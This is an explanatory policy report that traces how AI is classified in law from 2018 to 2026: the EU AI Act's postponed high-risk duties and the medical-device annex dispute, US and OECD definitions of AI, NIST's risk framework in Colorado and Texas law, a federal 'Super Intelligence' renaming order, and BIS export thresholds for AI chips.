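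Companies were by then preparing for duties with no agreed way to show compliance. Cooley reports that industry and member states raised serious concerns, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by fixed dates at the latest. JTC 21's progress would have helped determine when the law applied. Parliament and the member states in the Council chose fixed dates instead.

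| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first set of duties would have taken effect. Its preamble lists late standards as a reason for the delay, along with late common specifications and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) also says the postponement was partly meant to give companies the standards before the requirements begin. Delays at JTC 21, a private committee, therefore helped to postpone legislated requirements by 12 to 16 months, though they were one cause among several.

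The new dates also give companies a reason to launch early. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a product before the duties start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. A stroke program launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while the same program launched that September would have to comply at once. The exemption suits hardware better than AI, because substantially improving a model could end it.

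Critics of the act wanted more than a delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. Part of the EU's remedy also depends on the standards bodies that were late. The EU told the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", so that companies can comply with the AI Act and product law together.

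### The attempt to move medical devices

Annex I has two sections, and which one a product falls under matters as much as its class. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. Section B lists laws on products such as cars and aircraft. AI in those products can still be high-risk, but hardly any of the act applies to it directly. The EU is meant to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules later.

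In March 2026, Parliament voted to abolish Section A and move all its laws, including the MDR, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The acne program would have stayed in class IIa and kept its "high-risk" label, but without the duties that normally come with that label.

*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, supported the move and gave the example of AI that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already demonstrate clinical validity under the MDR and monitor the product after sale, and MedTech Europe argued that a separate procedure for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". This is overstated, because the notified body examines the AI requirements within the same device assessment, and those requirements address AI-specific problems such as bias in the training data. But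 the extra documentation is a real burden in an industry where, by the European Commission's count, about 90 percent of companies are small or medium-sized.

*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the health policy campaign group Health Action International, opposed the move. The group warned that AI devices would no longer face "meaningful high-risk obligations", and did not accept that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would close the gap. How serious the gap would be depends on how binding the obligation to copy those requirements is, and on its deadline.

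The Council wanted medical devices to stay in Section A, and MedTech Europe conceded in May 2026 that the Council had prevailed. Only machinery moved to Section B. In exchange, the Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other products begin. That deadline addresses much of the concern about a gap, at least for machinery.

The final text also made smaller changes to the inherited test. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs a third-party assessment only for something unrelated to safety, such as its use of radio spectrum. These changes help makers of connected appliances more than makers of diagnostic software, which is usually itself a regulated product.

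The more important change for medical devices is the Commission's new power to specify where particular AI Act duties may be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. It must do this by August 2027. Officials could then exempt the acne program from a duty while the MDR stays in Section A. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's text within three months.

This history is evidence against strong lock-in by statute. The EU reopened the arrangement less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, removed one product law from Section A and postponed the duties for the rest. But it made these changes before any product had to comply, so companies had not yet redesigned their software or paid for assessments under the new rules. Changing the rules after 2028 would be more expensive and would be a better test of lock-in.

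The device classes look more durable. Neither side in the dispute over Annex I proposed a new medical risk scale for AI, and moving the MDR to Section B would have increased the sector's reliance on device law. The classes would probably last without the AI Act, since 51 notified bodies already use them to certify devices from syringes to pacemakers. The act refers to device law instead of copying its classes, so a change to Rule 11 would automatically alter the act's reach. By contrast, the American bills on automated vehicles fix SAE's wording until an official decides to update it.

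### Device reform in December 2026

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR, arguing that several requirements were out of proportion to the risks. Companies and notified bodies had struggled with it from the start, and the EU had already extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

The proposal would also amend the AI Act's Annex I. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, much as Parliament had sought in the omnibus. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that the proposal would also change how software is classified. If the new rule put more programs in class I, those programs would leave the high-risk category even if the MDR remained in Section A.

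In early December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It has an interest in keeping such checks because its members earn money from them, but it also knows what they find.

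On 8 December the Council adopted its own negotiating position. In *Medizinprodukte* (2026), TÜV-Verband welcomes some of it but objects that it, too, would lower the safety requirements for AI. If that reading is right, the Council has moved somewhat towards the industry's view since the spring, when it insisted on keeping devices in Section A. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Until they do, medical devices remain in Section A, and the high-risk duties for them are due to begin on 2 August 2028.

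## 2018 to 2026: official definitions of AI and the NIST framework

Under the EU AI Act, a program for treating acne is high-risk only if it meets the Act's definition of an "AI system". That definition came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and Congress had already put an earlier version of it into American law. A definition limits the reach of every later duty that uses the term, even though it creates no duties on its own.

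The American definition of AI came from Congress rather than from NIST, the US standards institute. Congress defined AI in 2018 and again in a 2020 act, which also ordered NIST to write a framework for managing AI's risks. NIST's well-known AI Risk Management Framework provided a method for doing so, which Colorado and Texas later wrote into their laws.

### How the wording changed

Congress first enacted a definition of AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Much of the wording came from the FUTURE of AI Act, a 2017 bill that never passed. The definition has five descriptions, and a system that fits any one of them counts as AI. One covers systems that can "learn from experience", another those "designed to think or act like a human", and a third techniques meant to "approximate a cognitive task", though the act doesn't define "cognitive task".

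In May 2019, a nonbinding OECD recommendation defined AI differently, by what a system does with its objectives, and did not mention human thought. Congress used the OECD's sentence almost unchanged in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The definition appears at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024).

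In a second sentence, Congress added that AI systems perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models to propose options. The OECD's expert group had written a similar sentence, but its version also allowed people to build the model "manually". Congress left out that option, which was the clearest sign that hand-written rules could count as AI.

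NIST's framework followed in January 2023 and cited the OECD and an international technical standard as the sources of its definition, rather than the act that had commissioned it. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the OECD revised its own definition, and about a month later EU negotiators agreed on an AI Act that uses nearly the same words. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had relied on a list of techniques, including statistical methods and expert systems, that the Commission could have updated itself, but the final act has no such list.

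| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs | Autonomy and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, 2018 | Only in one of the five descriptions | Fits any of the five | No list | Each appears in some of the five |
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | "Make" outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | "Varying levels of autonomy" |
| US AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "Human-defined" | "Make" outputs; a second sentence adds automated modelling | The same three | Neither |
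| NIST, 2023 | "A given set of objectives" | "Generate" outputs | "Such as" the same three | Varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Infers" how to generate outputs | "Such as" the same three, plus content | Varying autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Infers" how to generate outputs | Same as the OECD's 2023 list | Varying autonomy; "may exhibit" adaptiveness |

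The two most important changes are the addition of "infers", which excludes some ordinary software, and of "content", which clearly covers programs that generate text or images. Removing "human-defined" also helps the definition cover systems that learn their objectives from training data.

In a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, Garcia and Tursman find that nearly every legal definition of AI belongs to one of four families. Two come from the 2018 defence act and the OECD text. A third began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress, and covers "automated decision systems" whether or not they use AI. The fourth covers general-purpose models, which some laws identify partly by the amount of computing power used in training. Insurers have since written a definition of generative AI for their own coverage exclusions.

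The handbook's interviews with legislative staff support the claim that classifications go unnoticed. Drafters often reused a whole definition, even for a law with a very different purpose, and knew little about the assumptions behind it. Garcia and Tursman also argue that Congress must now get its definitions right because the *Loper Bright* ruling on judicial deference prevents it from leaving them to agencies. This overstates the ruling's effect, since Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term.

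Both Biden and Trump have also used the 2020 definition in executive orders, including the January 2025 order on AI reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The definition probably lasted because drafters could cite it instead of arguing over a new one, and because few people had a reason to object to a definition that mostly governed research programmes and federal planning.

### Two systems, six definitions

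Suppose a lender gives each loan applicant two points for every year in the same job and three for owning a home, and a computer rejects anyone with fewer than ten. A manager made up the numbers, and they never change. The lender also uses a large language model, trained on a large amount of text, to draft letters to customers.

| Definition | The points rule | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act, 2018 | Arguable | Yes |
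| OECD, 2019 | Yes, read literally | Probably |
| US AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Probably not, if the second sentence is a requirement | Probably |
| NIST, 2023 | Yes, read literally | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Probably not | Yes |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Yes |

The points rule fits the OECD's 2019 definition well because a machine applies it, a human chose the objective, and the output is a decision that affects somebody's life. Read literally, the definition covers a great deal of ordinary office software. Under the 2018 act, the lender's opponent could argue that judging a borrower is a cognitive task and that the rule approximates it.

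Whether the points rule is AI under the 2020 act depends on the second sentence of the act's definition. Nobody fed past loans into a computer to build the rule, so it contains no model made "in an automated manner". The rule is therefore not AI if the sentence is a requirement, but it probably is if the sentence only describes how AI systems typically work. People who quote the definition often omit this sentence, as a Newsweek reporter and the law firm Wiley did in their accounts of Trump's September 2026 order.

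Language models are hard to fit into the older definitions. A letter to a customer is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision in any everyday sense, though a lawyer can call it a prediction because the model works by predicting the next piece of text. NIST avoided the difficulty by introducing its list of outputs with "such as", and the OECD's 2023 revision added "content" to its list.

The EU act's preamble says the definition should not cover systems based only on rules that people wrote for a machine to carry out automatically, which excludes the points rule. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines break the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, some autonomy, possible adaptiveness, an objective, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. A system does not have to show all seven throughout its life. Adaptiveness is optional, so a model that stops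 learning before its release still counts.

Inference is the element that excludes most software. According to the guidelines, inference includes machine learning and some systems that reason from knowledge supplied by experts. Database sorting, classic chess programs and forecasts that only use a past average fall outside the definition.

The guidelines are least clear about systems that fall between the lender's two. Suppose the lender replaced the manager's numbers with weights calculated from 20,000 past loans by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The new system learned from data, so it seems to infer, but the guidelines exclude certain established optimisation methods and name logistic regression as an example. A broad reading of that passage would exempt many of the credit scores now in use, even though the act lists AI that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk. The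 guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge would have good reason to prefer the act's list. Until a court rules, a lender that uses logistic regression can cite an official document to support its exemption.

### NIST's method

Congress gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework with public and private organisations. NIST asked for information in July 2021, issued a concept paper that December and two drafts in 2022, and held three workshops. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST staff wrote the text, and participants had no vote on it. The procedure was still more open than the one the FDA used for most of its medical AI categories, even though the NIST framework is not binding.

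The framework organises the work into four functions. "Govern" applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, its training and who answers for each system. Under "Map", the organisation establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under "Measure", it tests and tracks those risks. Under "Manage", it decides what to do about them, including whether to use the system at all. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome.

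Suppose the lender wants its language model to summarise loan applications for the staff who decide them.

1. Under govern, the lender names a manager who is responsible for the model and can switch it off.
2. Under map, staff record that the summaries will influence credit decisions and that a summary might leave out income from a second job.
3. Under measure, they compare 500 summaries with the original files and count the omissions, separately for applicants with irregular incomes.
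4. Under manage, they decide whether the omissions are rare enough to accept. If not, they might limit the model to applicants with one employer, or drop it.

NIST does not specify how many omissions are acceptable. The framework lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, privacy and the management of harmful bias, but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organisation, its regulators and the law. It has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificates. This flexibility allows both hospitals and banks to use the framework, but it is a weakness once a law makes compliance a defence. Two lenders could follow all four steps and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

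In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to programs that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks, including false statements presented with confidence, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024, taking its definition of AI from the OECD's revised text. The law required developers and deployers (organisations that use AI for important decisions about people) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), deployers could show this care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

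The act referred to the "latest version" of the framework. A deployer could instead use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, another recognised framework at least as strict, or one that the state's attorney general had designated. This provision mainly described what an adequate programme looked like. A separate provision created a true safe harbour by giving a defence to a company that discovered and corrected its own violation, for example through testing, and otherwise complied with one of these frameworks.

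Neither provision took effect. In August 2025 Colorado postponed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Government Technology reported. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it.

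Legislators introduced a replacement within days, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the vote was 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. It lists programmes aligned with NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 among the requirements the new law dropped. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law also removes the duty of care against discrimination. NIST's framework lost its place as a side effect, because the legislature removed the duties it helped companies to meet.

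The new law also replaces "high-risk AI" with "automated decision-making technology", which Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes as technology that processes personal data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The law applies where these outputs materially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. On that description, the lender's points rule may well fall within the law, although the old definition probably excluded it because it does not infer anything. A company could therefore have fewer duties per system but more systems to check. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

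The change is consistent with Garcia's argument in the Aspen handbook that some laws prompted by AI don't need to define it. A borrower who is refused a loan suffers the same harm whether a manager or a machine chose the scoring weights. The argument is weaker for duties that concern the technology itself, such as testing a model for invented facts.

Texas has kept its reference to NIST. Its AI act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and uses almost the same definition as Colorado's old law. It prohibits certain deliberate uses of AI, including unlawful discrimination and encouraging people to harm themselves, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through user feedback, testing or following state agencies' guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review, but only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's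 Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

The Texas defence is narrower than it first appears, because following NIST's text does not excuse a violation that somebody else discovers. The choice of document is also odd, because a lender accused over a conventional credit model would have to either cite a profile written for chatbots and image generators or choose another framework.

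The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. If NIST revises it, the new text applies to the defence at once, and companies that followed the old one may have to change their programmes. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Federal officials could change what a Texas company must do to protect itself without any vote in the Texas legislature. Under Colorado's first law, they could have weakened the standard for preventing discrimination in the same way. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a revised framework.

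### High-impact AI in federal agencies

Agencies also classify their own AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) told them to treat a system as "high-impact AI" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The category includes a model whose score largely determines who receives a disability benefit, but not a chatbot that gives an office's opening hours.

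For high-impact systems, an agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and offer a way to appeal its decisions where appropriate. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the system. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency's chief AI officer can decide in writing that a particular system does not qualify, or can waive a requirement.

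An agency can therefore avoid the duties by its own judgement, much as a carmaker can by choosing level 2. Having a person review the output does not automatically take a system out of the category, but the words "principal basis" give the agency wide discretion. It might say that its staff reach their own conclusions and treat the score as one factor among many, which an outsider would find hard to disprove.

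In 2024, under Biden, OMB used two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Less than three months after Trump took office, his OMB replaced them with a single category under a new name, but kept most of the precautions and the central test, which is the effect of the decision. OMB could easily drop the old names because no law required them. The test may have survived the change of government simply because it is sensible.

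Both memos take their definition of AI from the 2018 defence act. OMB's 2024 memo added that this definition excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules written by people. A federal agency that used the lender's points rule would not have been using AI, so its duties under the memo would not have applied, no matter how many people it refused.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the old name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went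 to "super intelligence", and that the order cites no other consultation.

The order changes the name but not the category, since it defines SI by reference to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants remain unchanged until amended. The lender's systems therefore have the same status under federal law as before, and OMB's memo still refers to "high-impact AI" unless OMB amends it.

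The new name is confusing because the technology industry already uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, while federal documents now also apply it to an email filter. In *AI by any other name?* (2026), Dickey advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that may not refer to the same systems in every setting. A company that sells to the federal government will probably need both in its contracts.

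NIST renamed its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order. Wiley quotes a statement on NIST's website that the agency "is working to update its communications" to include the new term. NIST's AI centre, previously CAISI, had become "CAISSI" by late November, when NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) applies the new term to an event held in May, four months before the order.

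The framework has kept its title. The renamed page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" after the change, and Wiley's account suggests that NIST need not hurry to rename it, because the order does not alter documents already issued. But NIST has renumbered at least one related series. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) describes attacks on "SI systems" and moves a publication from the "NIST AI" series to a new number. If NIST did the same to its Generative AI Profile, the title written into the Texas act would no longer exist. A court would probably accept a renamed successor as the "most recent version", but a company relying on the defence might not want to be the first to test this in court.

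Other agencies have been less consistent. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) draws on internal documents and recordings to report that NASA's leaders pushed staff to speed up the changes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a State Department page on securing the AI supply chain describes a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

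One regulator, the OCC, which supervises national banks, has altered the definition. Its guidance for examiners (OCC, 2026) cites the order and defines SI as the technologies covered by the 2020 definition "as well as the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". Nobody can inspect a technology's promise, so the same words in a binding rule would leave a bank unsure what the rule covered. They do little harm here, because the guidance mainly helps examiners judge risks that banks already have to manage.

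The same guidance suggests that the definition may matter less than those arguing over it assume. It advises examiners to classify risk by the possible consequences of a failure, how much the bank lets the system do and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the lender's points rule deserves more attention than its letter-writing model.

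The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Congress can also ignore the change. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has said that from next year Congress will use "SI" only for frontier models at or near the level of superintelligence, which would restore something close to the industry's meaning.

The order replaced the name on the president's signature alone, but a new legal category would need an act of Congress. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026. No report of a draft had appeared by 6 December, although Kratsios could have submitted one to the president without publishing it. Wiley expects any proposal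 to affect the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise NIST's AI standards work and federal AI research. Replacing the definition would mean checking every program that relies on it.

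## 2018 to 2026: export-control categories for AI chips

The defence act that put a definition of AI into American law in August 2018 also contained the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence to leave the country. In 2022, BIS used this power to create a legal category for advanced AI chips. The category is still in place, although BIS has repeatedly changed which countries exporters need a licence to ship to and how easily they can get one.

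### How an export code works

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) has five characters. In 3A090, the code for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. A D instead of the A would mean software. The last three digits identify the entry, which describes a product in technical terms and gives the reasons for controlling it, such as national security. Exporters usually classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure. Most consumer goods have no specific entry and rarely need a licence.

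The exporter must check whether the code requires a licence for the destination country, and whether the buyer or the intended use creates a separate requirement. BIS then reviews applications under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case review. BIS can therefore change a category's effect without changing its wording. A person who deliberately exports without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years.

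Congress wrote none of the technical criteria. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the agency's powers under the 2018 act, which include keeping a list of controlled items, requiring licences, and taking "any other action necessary" to carry out the act. The act also exempts BIS from notice and comment and from most ordinary judicial review.

### A narrow start with satellite images

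The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI. Software companies feared that controls on AI would restrict ordinary machine-learning tools.

The first AI control was much narrower. In January 2020, BIS issued an interim final rule on software for training a neural network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule covered only software that was specially designed for this purpose and could do all four of the following: let the user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle, on screen; adjust the examples for scale, colour and rotation; train the network on them; and use the network to find the object in new images.

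Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada. BIS classified it under ECCN 0D521, part of a temporary series for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent entry. Items are supposed to leave the series within a year unless BIS extends the period, which it did more than once for this software. Few products seem to have matched the description, so the control had little effect on the AI industry.

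### The October 2022 criteria

BIS had much more influence once it turned to hardware. In August 2022 it sent a letter to Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI. The letter required a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's best data-centre chip, the A100, and its coming successor, the H100. On 7 October, BIS replaced this private instruction with a public category, ECCN 3A090, and added 4A090 for computers that contain such chips. A chip was in 3A090 if it met both of these conditions:

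1. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
2. Its processing rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 times 16), and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set the threshold just below the A100's performance.

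Nvidia responded by reducing the speed at which its chips connect to other chips, one of the two measures in the rule. In November 2022 it announced the A800, a version of the A100 with a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 with a similarly reduced connection speed, followed in 2023. The H800's processing score was still more than three times BIS's limit, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because the rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds. The slower connection is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, though engineers can partly make up for it with better software.

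### TPP, performance density and the H20

In October 2023, BIS issued three rules on the same day. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* lists one on chips, one on chipmaking equipment and one that added companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. BIS dropped the connection speed from the definition of 3A090, which put the A800 and H800 inside the category. It also gave the processing score a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

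TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's highest theoretical rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up most of the computation in running a neural network. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations.

BIS added a second measure so that companies could not avoid the limit by buying many small chips in place of a few large ones:

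performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the logic parts of a chip that use three-dimensional transistors. Since November 2023, 3A090 has covered any data-centre chip that fits at least one row of this table.

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
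| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, assuming a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS does not allow the shortcut, so the rate it counts is half as high, about 989.5 trillion operations or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second. The H100's TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4. At 8 bits, the H100 performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same.

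Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. At 150 trillion operations per second, it would have been in 3A090. The H20's chip is the same size as the H100's, but much of it is switched off, so its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the table's last row starts.

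| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) | In 3A090 in October 2022? | In 3A090 from November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia also had to redesign a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are in the category only if their TPP reaches 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so Nvidia released a version for China that scored about 4,700.

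TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but not how fast it reads data from memory. A chip running a language model reads the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can reply. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. It was a poor chip for training large models but a good one for running them, and it was still outside the category.

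### The AI Diffusion Rule

By 2024, Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through other countries or renting them there. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy with few limits, about 120 countries had quotas, and countries under arms embargoes, such as China, remained almost entirely shut out.

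BIS expressed the quotas in TPP. A country in the middle group could normally import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without needing a licence or using up its country's quota. Large data-centre companies could apply for a special status with higher limits. In a little over two years, BIS had gone from using the measure to describe single chips to using it to ration computing power between countries. The rule also created a separate code, ECCN 4E091, for the trained weights of advanced models.

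The Trump administration stopped the rule before it had much effect. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Chipmakers and several governments had objected strongly to the quotas.

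But the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, where it had also moved some older provisions. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) traces one of them, a requirement dating from November 2023 that exporters get a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. After BIS suspended the rule in May 2025, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company could argue that the suspension covered this requirement too.

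BIS rejected that reading in guidance dated 31 May 2026, explaining that the requirement "predates the AI Diffusion Rule" and had applied all along (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, had left companies uncertain about the requirement for a year. Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice.

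### The H20 letter and the January 2026 rule

On 9 April 2025, before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The letter also applied to other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. In July the company said that US officials had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging their own companies from buying the chip.

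The H20's TPP remained 2,368 and the criteria for 3A090 did not change during these reversals. Nvidia had put a lot of engineering work into staying outside the category, but officials sent a letter that removed the benefit in a day, and they later made a promise that partly restored it.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so it has the same TPP and is far inside 3A090. BIS put this policy into a final rule on 15 January 2026, again without taking comments first. The rule replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review if the chip meets both of these limits:

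- a TPP of less than 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second

The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. BIS also names the MI325X, from Nvidia's competitor AMD. AMD's published speed of 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives the chip a TPP of about 20,918, which is 0.4 percent below the limit of 21,000. BIS seems to have set that limit to admit this existing chip, much as it set the 2022 performance threshold at 4,800 to restrict another. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well over the limit.

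A chip that meets the limits still needs a licence, and the exporter must satisfy several other conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Total shipments of it to China and Macau may not exceed half the number American customers have received. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them, and must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

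The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the same chips go straight from a factory abroad, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States to qualify, and the government imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips there the day before the rule appeared. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

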